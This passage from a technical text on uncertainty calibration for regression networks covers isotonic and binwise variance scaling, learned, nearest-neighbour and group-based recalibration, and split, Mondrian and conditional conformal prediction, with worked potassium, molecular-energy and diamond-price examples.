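The corrected variance of a new case is f(σ²). Suppose five calibration cases, in order of stated variance, have squared errors of 0.04, 0.10, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.15. Wherever this sequence falls, isotonic regression averages neighbouring values until it no longer falls, which gives 0.04, 0.08, 0.08, 0.175 and 0.175. The averaging determines the bins, so nobody has to choose them. Unlike the shares in quantile recalibration, squared errors fluctuate a lot, so isotonic regression merges many cases here.

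The curve is least reliable at its ends. If the calibration case with the lowest predicted variance happens to have a tiny error, it forms a step of its own, and a new case at that end then gets an uncertainty close to zero.

Busk and colleagues tested the method on an ensemble of five networks that predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms. On 13,885 test molecules, the curve multiplied the stated variances by 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.53 across molecules. They attribute this reduction to averaging the five predictions, which lowered the errors but not the stated variance. They say the curve worked better than a single factor but give no figures for the comparison.

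They also trained an ensemble on one collection of molecules and tested it on a more varied one, calibrating on molecules common to both. The curve multiplied the variances by 135 on average, and the ENCE on the new molecules was only 2.2%. The quantiles were still wrong because the errors weren't Gaussian, and correcting the variance doesn't change the shape of the distribution.

The curve is flat within each merged block, so many cases end up with identical uncertainties. Pernot (2023), in *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression*, found only 138 distinct values among the 13,885 test molecules, with about 1,500 molecules sharing a single value. Equal-sized bins split these blocks, so the ENCE depends on which of the tied molecules go into which bin. With 50 bins, the ENCE was 6.3% in the original order of the data and 33% when Pernot sorted the tied molecules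 by the size of their errors.

Random reordering had a much smaller effect, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, but it could still change whether the model passed Pernot's extrapolation test. When the test used the ENCE, the model failed in the original order but passed in about 8% of random orders. When the test used the variance of the z-scores instead, the model passed in about 34% of random orders. Pernot recommends reporting how much the result varies between orders, or using centred isotonic regression, a variant that doesn't create ties.

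### A test on molecular energies

Pernot tested binwise scaling on the same ensemble's uncorrected predictions, using 10,000 molecules to fit the factors and the 13,885 test molecules to check them. The mean squared z-score on the calibration set was 0.31, so the stated standard deviations were about 1.8 times too large. The mean squared z-score also rose with the stated uncertainty, so no single factor could correct the standard deviations at every level of uncertainty.

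Pernot tried between 2 and 99 bins and compared the results with those of isotonic regression. Pernot then divided the test molecules into 100 new bins by stated uncertainty to test consistency, and by molecular mass or the share of heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen) to test adaptivity. The table gives the ZMSE on the test molecules for each way of binning, and the last column gives it with all molecules in one bin.

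| Correction | By stated uncertainty | By mass | By heteroatoms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| 20 bins of stated uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 40 bins of stated uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 80 bins of stated uncertainty | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 80 bins of mass | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 400 bins of uncertainty and mass | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
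| Isotonic regression | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Simulated calibrated errors | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Consistency was best with 20 to 40 bins. The ENCE fell to about 10% at 40 bins and then rose slightly. Adaptivity needed 50 to 80 bins to match isotonic regression reliably, and even then the ZMSE by mass was about three times the simulated value. Neither consistency nor adaptivity reached its simulated value with any number of bins.

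The simulated values assume Gaussian errors, and heavier tails would raise them. Chance may therefore explain some of the remaining gap in consistency, but the larger gap by mass is harder to explain by chance. Pernot also counted how many of the 100 test bins had a mean squared z-score compatible with 1, which should be about 95. With 40 correction bins, the 95% confidence interval for this share was 80–93% when the test bins were grouped by stated uncertainty, but only 54–73% when they were grouped by mass. Adjusting the 40 factors to directly optimise consistency raised the interval for stated uncertainty to 83–96%, which just includes the 95% target.

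Correcting by stated uncertainty barely improves adaptivity here because stated uncertainty is almost unrelated to mass. Each mass range contains a similar mix of stated uncertainties, so the correction changes all the ranges by about the same amount.

Binning by mass did worse on new molecules. With 20 bins of mass, the ZMSE by mass was 0.27 on the calibration set and 0.35 on the test set. With 80 bins, it fell to 0.14 on the calibration set but rose to 0.40 on the test set. The extra factors fitted chance differences between the calibration molecules.

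Crossing 20 bins of stated uncertainty with 20 bins of mass gave the best adaptivity on the test set, but the worst overall calibration. Pernot also grouped the molecules by their numbers of oxygen and nitrogen atoms, which gave no clear improvement. Pernot concludes that simple corrections after training are unlikely to achieve both consistency and adaptivity, which is a broad claim to base on one dataset. The results for the best numbers of bins are also slightly optimistic, because Pernot identified those numbers from the test results.

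### The trade-off in bin size

Like the global factor, a factor fitted on the n cases in a bin has a relative error of about 1/√(2n) if the errors are Gaussian. If we divide M calibration cases equally among N bins, each factor is fitted on M/N cases and has a relative error of about √(N/(2M)).

More bins increase this noise but reduce the local error that remains within each bin. Suppose the right factor rises steadily from the lowest stated uncertainty to the highest, and the largest factor is about 1.5 times the smallest. The difference between their natural logarithms is then R = 0.4. Each bin covers a range of R/N, and values spread evenly over that range have a standard deviation of R/(N√12). Combining the two errors gives

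$$\text{typical error}\approx\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{12N^2}+\frac{N}{2M}},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\quad N=\left(\frac{R^2M}{3}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With 10,000 calibration cases, the best number is 8.

| Bins | Cases per bin | Local error left in the bins | Noise in the factors | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 11.5% | 0.7% | 11.6% |
| 8 | 1,250 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 250 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
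| 400 | 25 | 0.03% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

With 400 bins, the corrected uncertainties are less accurate than with a single factor. A 14% error in the factor is large enough to matter, because a nominal 90% interval then covers 84% of cases if the factor is too small and 94% if it is too large.

More bins are worthwhile if the right factor varies more. If the largest factor were 20 times the smallest, the formula would give about 31 bins, which is within the range that worked best for the molecular energies. The best number of bins grows with the cube root of the calibration set's size, so doubling it takes eight times as many cases. Heavy-tailed errors make the factors noisier and so favour fewer bins.

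Noise in the factors also makes average calibration worse on new data. Suppose the right factor is 1 in two equally common bins, but the fitted factors are 0.9 and 1.1. On new cases, the mean squared z-score is 1/0.81 = 1.23 in the first bin and 1/1.21 = 0.83 in the second, which averages 1.03. The average exceeds 1 because a factor that is too small raises the squared z-scores more than one that is too large by the same amount lowers them. For Gaussian errors and n calibration cases per bin, the expected mean squared z-score on new cases is n/(n − 2).

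The 400 two-way bins in the molecular test hold 25 cases each on average, for which the formula gives 1.09. The overall value of 0.17 in the table corresponds to about 1.19 if the corrected uncertainties were too small, and heavy tails could explain why this is higher than 1.09. With 40 bins, the formula gives only 1.008. The overall values of 0.02 to 0.04 for 20 to 80 bins may be due to chance, because the mean squared z-scores of the calibration and test sets already differed by about 4% before the correction.

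### Correcting by the predicted distribution

Song and colleagues let the correction depend on the predicted mean and the stated standard deviation together. They recalibrate quantiles, but each case gets its own map from a family with three parameters:

$$R(p)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-[a\log p-b\log(1-p)+c]\big)}.$$

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the predicted distribution stays the same. Lowering a and b together widens it, changing c shifts it, and unequal values of a and b make it lopsided. For our patient, setting a = b = 0.7 and c = 0 raises the predicted chance of a potassium level above 5.2 mmol/l from 6% to 13%.

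Few calibration cases share the same predicted mean and standard deviation, so we can't fit the parameters separately for each pair. Song and colleagues instead estimate them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have similar outputs. The inputs are the predicted mean and standard deviation, so patients with similar predictions get similar corrections. The exact calculation is intractable, so fitting needs a fairly complicated approximation.

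They tested the method on six datasets with 442 to 19,735 cases and four kinds of model. It usually gave the best likelihood, but they fitted the models and the corrections on the same training data. It also made little difference to some models that already predicted a different uncertainty for each case. With one such model on an aerofoil-noise dataset, three of the four versions of the correction gave a worse likelihood than no correction. With other models, the correction improved bad predictions. It reduced a dropout network's mean squared error on the aerofoil-noise dataset from 1,032 to between 61 and 65.

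Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, replace the Gaussian process with a small neural network:

1. For each calibration case, compute nine quantiles of the predicted distribution, from 10% to 90%.
2. Train a network with two hidden layers of 20 units. It takes the nine quantiles and a level τ, and outputs the value that the true result should fall below with probability τ. The training loss is the pinball loss, averaged over random levels.
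3. For a new case, enter its nine quantiles and ask for whichever levels are needed.

The predicted distribution can have any shape. If it is Gaussian, the nine quantiles depend only on the mean and standard deviation, so the small network only has to learn a two-dimensional relationship. Kuleshov and Deshpande prove that the result approaches auto-calibration as the calibration set grows, without making the average loss worse in the long run. The proof assumes that the small network learns the true distribution of outcomes for each predicted distribution. They held out at most 500 cases for calibration, and the proof doesn't establish whether that is enough.

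On eight small datasets, the new method usually had a lower average pinball loss than Song and colleagues' method, but the difference was often smaller than the margin of error. On one dataset, ordinary quantile recalibration of a dropout network had a lower loss than the new method (28.6 against 31.3). The largest gain again came from better predictions. For a linear model of yacht data, the loss fell from 2.43 to 0.35 as the mean absolute error fell from 6.17 to 0.90. The pinball loss rewards accuracy and sharpness as well as calibration, so these results aren't direct evidence of auto-calibration.

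Neither method can apply different corrections to cases that have the same predicted distribution, such as those in the quiet and noisy halves of the original two-group example.

### Correcting by similar inputs

To separate those two halves, the correction needs information that isn't in the predicted distribution. Torres, Nott and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Local Recalibration of Neural Networks*, use the calibration cases most similar to the new one:

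1. Compute the PIT value of every calibration case.
2. Choose a layer of the network, or the input itself, and find the k calibration cases closest to the new case there.
3. Convert each neighbour's PIT value into the corresponding quantile of the new case's predicted distribution.
4. Give closer neighbours more weight and use the resulting values as a sample from the corrected distribution.

Suppose our patient's five nearest neighbours have PIT values of 0.02, 0.30, 0.55, 0.90 and 0.99. The patient's prediction is 4.6 with a standard deviation of 0.39, so these PIT values correspond to 3.80, 4.40, 4.65, 5.10 and 5.51 mmol/l. With equal weights, the new prediction is their average, 4.69. If k equals the size of the calibration set and all weights are equal, the method is ordinary quantile recalibration.

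In practice, k has to be much larger than five. With 100 equally weighted neighbours, the coverage of a 90% interval has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 1 point. Unequal weights increase the standard error. A larger k also brings in less similar cases, so the trade-off is the same as for bins.

Torres and colleagues tried the method on a straight-line model with constant noise, although the simulated data followed a curve and had noise that grew with the input. They had 10,000 calibration cases and used 1,000 neighbours. The 95% intervals covered 93.8% of cases before correction, 94.7% after a global correction and 95.0% after the local one. Coverage therefore differed little, but the mean squared gap between predicted and true means was about 14,500 before correction, 14,800 after the global one and only 304 after the local one.

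They also predicted the prices of 53,940 diamonds. The network's 90% intervals covered 93.3% of prices before correction, 89.6% after the nearest-neighbour correction and 89.8% after global quantile recalibration. Kuleshov and Deshpande's method left coverage at 93.4%. Only the nearest-neighbour method reduced the root-mean-square error, from $558 to $543. Torres and colleagues show local PIT values around only two diamonds, which is weak evidence that the local correction was better calibrated locally than the global one.

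If distances are measured between inputs with many variables, even the nearest cases may not be very similar, and irrelevant variables affect the distances as much as relevant ones. A later layer has fewer dimensions, but training may have discarded information about things that affect the noise but not the prediction, such as movement during an ECG. In Torres and colleagues' simulations, the choice of layer had little effect on accuracy. Predictions are also slow, because the method has to search the calibration set for every new case.

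### Learning the groups

Wang, Wang and Zhan (2026), in *CondUQ*, train a second network to sort cases into groups with similar errors. The method has three stages:

1. The second network takes the input, or features from inside the main model, and assigns each training case to one of K groups. Its loss is low when the errors within each group follow a Gaussian distribution.
2. The trained network sorts the calibration cases, and a separate Gaussian is fitted to the errors in each group. If one Gaussian fits badly, a mixture of several takes its place.
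3. A new case gets the error distribution of its group.

The method doesn't use the stated standard deviation, so it also works for models that output only a prediction. It can find differences in noise because pooling a quiet group and a noisy group, each with Gaussian errors, gives heavier tails than a Gaussian. But if the pooled errors are already Gaussian, the loss gives no reason to split them, even when a split would be useful. For example, if potassium levels are Gaussian, a model that predicts 3.99 mmol/l for everybody has Gaussian errors, although an ECG could tell many of the patients apart.

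Wang and colleagues sorted a million satellite-positioning measurements into 6 groups. They also sorted about 15 million pairs of photographs, from which a network estimates how the camera turned, into 12 groups. For one of the camera angles, the fitted standard deviations ranged from 0.16 to 5.62 degrees across groups, and each group's errors were much closer to Gaussian than the pooled errors. A third experiment predicted the movement of an object pushed by a simulated agent. The group with the largest errors still had heavy tails, so the Gaussian fitted that group worst.

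Training also needs a penalty for unequal group sizes. Without it, only 4 of the 12 groups in the object-pushing experiment received any cases, and one group held 78% of them. With the penalty, all 12 groups received cases and the largest held 17.5%.

Most of the evidence comes from the calibration sets on which Wang and colleagues fitted the Gaussians. Overfitting is hardly a concern, because they fitted only a few parameters to so many cases. But the calibration photographs came from the same scenes as the training photographs, so we don't know how well the groups would work in a new building. Wang and colleagues leave inputs unlike the training data to future work.

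They did test the satellite groups on a later day. Giving less weight to measurements from noisier groups reduced the position error by 18% to 22% along the three axes, compared with equal weights. Like HypUC's entropy filter, this result tests only the relative sizes of the uncertainties, not their calibration. The position errors also matched their predicted spread more closely than with equal weights, which is more relevant to calibration.

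### Choosing the variable and the number of bins

A sensible first step is to fit a single factor and then plot the mean squared z-score against the stated uncertainty, the predicted value and any input that might affect the noise. These plots can use the calibration set, leaving the test set for the final check.

| Pattern after fitting a single factor | Correction to try |
|---|---|
| Steady rise or fall with stated uncertainty | Isotonic scaling, or a few bins of stated uncertainty |
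| Differences between low and high predictions | Bins of the predicted value, wider where cases are scarce |
| Differences with a known feature, such as age | A separate factor for each range of that feature |
| Differences with both prediction and stated uncertainty | A learned recalibrator |
| Differences that no single variable explains, with plenty of data | Nearest neighbours or learned groups |
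| No clear pattern | Keep the single factor |

If several variables show a pattern, the first to correct is the one that matters most for the user's decision. If that variable is a group, such as an age range, group-wise conformal methods can also correct each group's intervals separately.

The cube-root formula gives a starting point for the number of bins. With 4,000 calibration patients and a largest factor about 1.5 times the smallest, it gives 6 bins of about 670 patients each, and with 500 patients it gives 3. Bins of fewer than 100 patients are rarely worthwhile, because each factor then has an error of more than 7% even if the prediction errors are Gaussian.

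We can then try a few bin counts, including one, and compare the likelihood of held-out data under each, leaving out parts of the calibration set in turn, as in cross-fitting. If several counts do about equally well, the smallest is the safest choice.

To correct for both stated uncertainty and age, we can fit 20 factors by stated uncertainty, apply them, and then fit 20 more by age to the corrected z-scores. This takes 40 factors, compared with 400 if we bin by both variables at once. With 10,000 calibration cases, each factor is fitted to 500 cases instead of 25. The method assumes that the age correction is about the same at every level of stated uncertainty, which we can check by plotting the corrected z-scores against age separately for low and high uncertainties.

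## Conformal intervals and the guarantees they carry

Most of the corrections described so far do not guarantee that their intervals will have the right coverage on new cases. Conformal prediction does, whatever the shape of the errors and however poor the network. The usual version for deep networks is split conformal prediction, which uses separate data for training and calibration.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

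The method needs a score that is large when a prediction is bad. For a network that predicts a standard deviation σ, a natural choice is the absolute error divided by σ, the ratio from the hyperfine method.

1. Train the network and then leave it unchanged.
2. For each of the n calibration cases, calculate the ratio rᵢ = |yᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ.
3. Sort the ratios and take the one at position k, where ξ is the nominal level and the brackets mean rounding up:

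$$k=\lceil \xi\,(n+1)\rceil.$$

4. For a new case, output the interval μ ± r₍ₖ₎σ.

With 100 calibration patients and a nominal level of 95%, k is 0.95 × 101 = 95.95, rounded up to 96. Suppose the 96th smallest ratio is 2.3. For our patient, who has a prediction of 4.6 mmol/l and a stated standard deviation of 0.39, the interval is then 4.6 ± 2.3 × 0.39, or 3.70 to 5.50 mmol/l.

If k is larger than n, there is no such ratio and the interval is infinite. A finite 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 calibration cases, and a finite 90% interval needs at least 9.

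### Why the coverage is right

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from the same population satisfy this.

Imagine adding the new patient's ratio, which we don't know yet, to the 100 calibration ratios. If there are no ties, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101. It is no larger than the 96th smallest calibration ratio exactly when its rank is 96 or lower, and the interval contains the true value in exactly those cases. The coverage is therefore 96/101, or 95.05%. In general,

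$$P\big(Y\in \mu(X)\pm r_{(k)}\sigma(X)\big)=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge\xi,$$

because k is at least ξ(n + 1). Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, and ties can only raise it further. Taking the 95th of the 100 ratios, which might seem the obvious choice, would give only 95/101, or 94.1%.

The proof doesn't use the Gaussian distribution, and σ could even be random. But the network must not depend on the calibration cases. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee fails if we choose between two trained models by their errors on the calibration set, because the chosen model may have done better on those cases partly by luck. Using the calibration set to decide when to stop training causes the same problem.

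Repeated recordings also break exchangeability. If many calibration patients contribute two ECGs each and the new patient is someone else, the orders are no longer equally likely. Keeping one randomly chosen ECG per patient solves this. A change in the mix of patients also breaks exchangeability and is harder to fix.

### What the guarantee averages over

The 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new patients. If many hospitals each drew their own 100 calibration patients and then tested one new patient, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the blood-test result in the long run. A single hospital uses the multiplier from one calibration set for every patient, so its long-run coverage may be above or below 95%.

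We can calculate how much the hospital's coverage varies. Each calibration ratio exceeds some share of all future ratios. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, these n shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The hospital's coverage is the k-th smallest share, so it follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For 95% intervals, this gives the following values.

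| Calibration cases | Ratio that sets the width | Average coverage | Coverage for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | the largest | 95.2% | 86.1% to 99.7% |
| 100 | the 96th | 95.0% | 91.1% to 98.0% |
| 1,000 | the 951st | 95.0% | 93.8% to 96.1% |
| 10,000 | the 9,501st | 95.0% | 94.6% to 95.4% |

With 100 calibration cases, a hospital has a 44% chance of coverage below 95% and a 2% chance of coverage below 90%. If that is too risky, it can use a higher rank. Taking the 99th ratio instead of the 96th lowers the chance of coverage below 95% to about 4%, but the intervals are wider and cover 98% on average.

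Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that split conformal prediction controls coverage for a single calibration set without modification. Full conformal prediction doesn't always control coverage for a single dataset, though it has the same average guarantee. It uses all the data for both training and calibration, and in principle it refits the model for every possible outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which its 95% intervals miss every new case in about 5% of datasets. Their score is highly artificial, so the example limits what can be proved, but such a failure is unlikely in practice.

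The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of patient. In the original two-group example, conformal 90% intervals still cover only 80% of the noisy half. When σ does vary between patients, the conformal method multiplies every σ by the same number, as global scaling does, so the relative widths of the intervals don't change.

### Conformalized quantile regression

In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) wanted intervals whose width follows the noise more closely. They criticized dividing errors by an estimated spread, because the spread is estimated from training errors, which are far too small when the network overfits. Conformal calibration then multiplies the spread by a large number, which corrects the average width but can't restore lost information about which cases are noisy. The σ predicted by a two-output network has the same weakness.

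Their method starts with a network that predicts two quantiles, such as the 5% and 95% quantiles for a 90% interval. Each calibration case then gets the score

$$E_i=\max\{q_{\text{lo}}(x_i)-y_i,\;\; y_i-q_{\text{hi}}(x_i)\}.$$

The score is positive if the true value lies outside the predicted interval and negative if it lies inside. For a calibration patient with quantiles of 4.0 and 5.1 mmol/l, the score is 0.1 if the blood test is 5.2 and −0.3 if the blood test is 4.8. We take the score at position k, as before, and move both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount. If this score is negative, the intervals get narrower. The coverage proof is the same, because it works for any score that we fix before calibration.

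Romano and colleagues compared methods on 11 datasets, with 20 random splits of each. They divided the outcomes in each dataset by their mean absolute value, so the interval lengths below have no unit.

| Method, using neural networks | Average length of 90% intervals | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, same width for every case | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| Conformal, error divided by estimated spread | 1.81 | 90.0% |
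| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.1% |
| Quantile regression without calibration | 1.49 | 88.5% |

The second method used a separate network, trained on the first network's errors, to estimate the spread. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a two-output network trained on the likelihood would have done. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, proved under additional assumptions that the quantile method is asymptotically efficient, meaning roughly that no valid method gives shorter intervals in very large samples.

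All the variation in width comes from the quantile network. Calibration adds the same amount to every interval, so it can't correct quantiles that are wrong in one region. Suppose the predicted 90% interval is right for the quiet half, at ±1.64, but only ±2.47 for the noisy half, where it should be ±4.93. Calibration adds about 1.40 at each end, which brings coverage to 90% overall, but 99.8% in the quiet half and 80% in the noisy half. Multiplying every width by the same factor instead would give 99% and 81%. Neither score guarantees local coverage, though the ERT of Braun and colleagues or a worst-slab search can be used to check for uneven coverage afterwards.

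The misses could also all fall at one end, for example all in patients with high potassium, and the guarantee would still hold. Romano and colleagues offer a version that calibrates each end separately, so that at most 5% of true values fall beyond each. In their experiments it raised the average interval length from 1.40 to 1.58, which seems acceptable if only one kind of miss is dangerous.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

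*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman about methods that guarantee 95% coverage for essentially every individual input, whatever the distribution of the data. If no exact input has a positive probability of occurring, as with ECGs, the intervals from such a method must have infinite expected length.

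Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. For any ECG x and any potassium level y, however implausible, the population can be changed slightly so that one patient in a million has exactly this ECG and every such patient has potassium y. The guarantee has to hold in the changed population too, so the interval for x must contain y at least 95% of the time.

But 1,000 calibration patients from the changed population have at most a 0.1% chance of including one of the added patients. If they include none, the calibration data have the same distribution as data from the original population. In the original population, the method's interval for x must therefore contain y at least 94.9% of the time. Making the added patients rarer brings this bound as close to 95% as we like. The same argument applies to every y, so the interval for x must contain each of 4, 400 and 4 million mmol/l with at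 least 95% probability.

A method that ignores the data could do just as well by outputting an interval that contains every possible number 95% of the time and an empty interval the other 5%. The result applies even when the real population is smooth, because the method has to allow for populations that aren't smooth.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. One way to achieve this is to use 99.5% intervals for everybody. Even if all the misses, which are 0.5% of cases, fall in one such group, they make up at most 5% of that group. Their main theorem shows that no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this if a group can be any set of inputs.

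They regard this solution as unsatisfactory because the intervals are so wide. For Gaussian errors with constant noise, however, a 99.5% interval is only 43% wider than a 95% one, which some users might accept. The increase is larger with heavier tails or smaller groups. Limiting the groups in advance is usually better.

### Separate calibration for each group

If the groups don't overlap, we can run split conformal prediction separately in each one, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. A new patient gets the multiplier from their own group, and the rank argument applies within the group, so coverage is at least 95% there too. The groups can depend on anything we know before the blood test, including age, the predicted value and the stated uncertainty.

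If we can recognise the noisy recordings in the two-group example, we can give them their own, larger multiplier, and both halves will have the right coverage.

Each group needs its own calibration cases, and the table of realised coverage applies to each group separately. Splitting 200 patients into ten equal groups leaves only 20 per group, so coverage can easily be 86% in one group and over 99% in another.

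We also have to choose the groups without looking at the calibration outcomes. If we drew the boundaries around calibration cases with small errors, new cases in the same group would tend to have larger errors. For a single input variable, *CRPS-Optimal Binning for Univariate Conformal Regression* (2026) uses the CRPS to choose the number and edges of the bins instead of leaving them to the user.

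### Guarantees for overlapping groups

An 85-year-old woman belongs to both the group of women and the group of patients over 80. Mondrian calibration would need a separate group for each combination, and ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations. Barber and colleagues instead calculate a multiplier for each group and give each patient the largest multiplier among their groups. The resulting intervals are valid, but they can be slow to compute and too wide.

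Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a less wasteful method. They start from the fact that an interval C(X) has coverage ξ for essentially every input exactly when

$$E\big[f(X)\,\big(\mathbf 1\{Y\in C(X)\}-\xi\big)\big]=0$$

for every function f of the input, where the indicator **1** is 1 if the interval contains the true value and 0 if it doesn't. Since no useful method can guarantee this for every f, they require it only for a chosen class. If f can only be a constant, the requirement is average coverage. If f can also be 1 for women and 0 for men, it includes coverage among women.

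For a list of groups, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a possible value y for the new patient, calculate its ratio, and add the patient to the calibration set with that ratio.
2. Fit a threshold for the ratios by minimising the pinball loss at level ξ. Each patient's threshold is the sum of one number for each group they belong to.
3. Keep y in the interval if the new patient's ratio is no larger than their threshold.
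4. Repeat for other values of y. Gibbs and colleagues give a shortcut that avoids trying them all.

Once the fit has minimised the loss, slightly changing the number for women can't lower it, so a share ξ of the women have ratios below their thresholds, apart from a few whose ratios lie exactly on them. The fit includes the new patient on the same terms as everyone else, so if that patient is a woman, the chance that her ratio falls below her threshold is also ξ. With a single group containing everyone, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction.

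Coverage in each group G is at least ξ. For continuous ratios, it is also at most

$$\xi+\frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1)\,P(X\in G)}.$$

With ten groups and 1,000 calibration cases, a 90% interval covers between 90% and 95% of a group that makes up a fifth of patients. For a group that makes up a twentieth, the upper limit exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative. A randomised version gives exactly 90% coverage in every group, but the same ECG could get two different intervals.

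Including the new patient in the fit matters when there are many groups. Gibbs and colleagues simulated ordinary quantile regression on the calibration scores, which leaves the new case out. Coverage was noticeably too low when there was one fitted parameter for every 10 or 20 calibration cases. Bai and colleagues proved a similar shortfall for linear models. Gibbs and colleagues' method, which includes the new case, kept coverage close to the target.

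The guarantee covers only the groups on the list. Coverage among women and among patients over 80 doesn't imply coverage among women over 80, so we have to list that group too if it matters. The guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets.

Gibbs and colleagues extend the method to very flexible classes, such as all smooth weightings of the inputs. Exact coverage is then not achievable, so they add a penalty to the fit and estimate how far coverage will fall short for any weighting the user specifies. In a simulated example, these estimates closely matched the observed coverage.

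*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) also relaxes the target, by controlling a norm of the coverage errors across inputs. Raising local miss rates to a power before averaging them penalises misses concentrated in a few places. In the two-group example, the miss rates are about 0% and 20%. Their plain average is 10%, but their root mean square is 14%, so these intervals would fail a 10% limit on the root mean square.

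### Weighting calibration cases by nearness

Instead of groups, localised conformal prediction uses weights. Each calibration case gets a weight that falls with its distance from the new case, say from 1 for an identical ECG towards 0 for a very different one. The new case gets weight 1, and we treat its unknown ratio as infinite. The multiplier is the smallest value for which the ratios up to it carry at least 95% of the total weight. If all the weights are equal, this is split conformal prediction. If the weights of the calibration cases add up to less than 19, the interval is infinite, so the method can't produce a narrow interval from a handful of neighbours.

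This simple version loses the guarantee of average coverage because its weights are centred on the new case. The new case is then treated differently from the calibration cases, so the rank argument fails. Randomised localised conformal prediction restores the guarantee by centring the weights on a random point near the new case. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) treats both versions as weighted quantiles and measures how far a set of weights departs from one that would guarantee average coverage.

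Neither version gives an exact guarantee at the new input. Local coverage will be good if nearby cases have similar ratios, the same assumption behind other nearest-neighbour corrections. Choosing how fast the weights fall with distance involves the same trade-off as choosing the number of neighbours.

### How close the hyperfine rule comes

The hyperfine method also sets its intervals from a ranked ratio in each bin of the predicted value. For a bin with m calibration cases, the two ranks are

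$$k_{\text{hyperfine}}=\lfloor \xi m\rfloor+1,\qquad k_{\text{conformal}}=\lceil \xi(m+1)\rceil.$$

To compare the two ranks, let ξm = a + f, where a is a whole number and f is the fractional part. The hyperfine rank is a + 1. The conformal rank is a + f + ξ rounded up, which is a + 1 if f + ξ is at most 1 and a + 2 otherwise. It therefore either equals the hyperfine rank or is one higher.

At a nominal level of 95%, the ranks agree only if m or m + 1 is a multiple of 20.

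| Cases in the bin | Hyperfine rank | Its average coverage | Conformal rank | Its average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 11 (infinite interval) | 100% |
| 20 | 20 | 95.2% | 20 | 95.2% |
| 21 | 20 | 90.9% | 21 | 95.5% |
| 100 | 96 | 95.0% | 96 | 95.0% |
| 110 | 105 | 94.6% | 106 | 95.5% |

The hyperfine rank is always greater than ξm, which makes the rule's average coverage in a bin greater than ξm/(m + 1). Coverage so defined falls short of the nominal level by less than ξ/(m + 1), which is under 1 percentage point for 100 cases and under 0.1 for 1,000. The rule therefore almost has a distribution-free guarantee for each bin of the predicted value, though Upadhyay and colleagues do not mention this.

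There are two reasons for "almost" besides the missing rank. They take the outer bin edges from the calibration outcomes, and they also used the calibration set for validation, so the new case and the calibration cases are not strictly exchangeable. With hundreds of thousands of calibration ECGs, this probably matters much less than the small bins at the extremes.

To turn the rule into a proper Mondrian method, we only need to fix the bin edges beforehand (for example, from predictions on the training data), calibrate on fresh cases, and use the conformal rank. A bin with fewer than 19 cases then gives an infinite 95% interval, whereas the hyperfine rule would have given a finite one with too little coverage. This is another reason to use wider bins where predictions are rare.

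Choosing the bins from the data is harder. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel describe a method by Van der Laan and Alaa that guarantees coverage given a recalibrated prediction, but it takes a lot of computation and its intervals can only be approximated in practice. For a fixed network and a large calibration set, fixed bins are the simpler choice.

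## When a calibrated interval still misleads

A 90% interval can pass every check in the earlier sections and still mislead the person who relies on it. The checks were run on one set of cases, but that person may care about another, such as the extreme ones, or may use the model after conditions have changed. They may also misunderstand what the interval measures.

### Rare true values

Even an ideal model has poor coverage among cases with rare true values. Suppose a quantity Y follows a standard Gaussian, and an instrument adds independent Gaussian noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. The model's only input is the resulting measurement X. Half of the variance in X is noise, so Y given X follows a Gaussian with mean X/2 and variance 1/2. An ideal model predicts exactly this distribution. Its 90% interval is X/2 ± 1.16, which contains 90% of true values at every value of X.

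Among cases whose true value is 2.5, the measurements average 2.5, so the predictions average 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The interval reaches 2.5 only if the prediction is at least 2.5 − 1.16 = 1.34, which happens in 43% of these cases.

| True value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the ideal 90% intervals | 98% | 91% | 63% | 43% | 25% |

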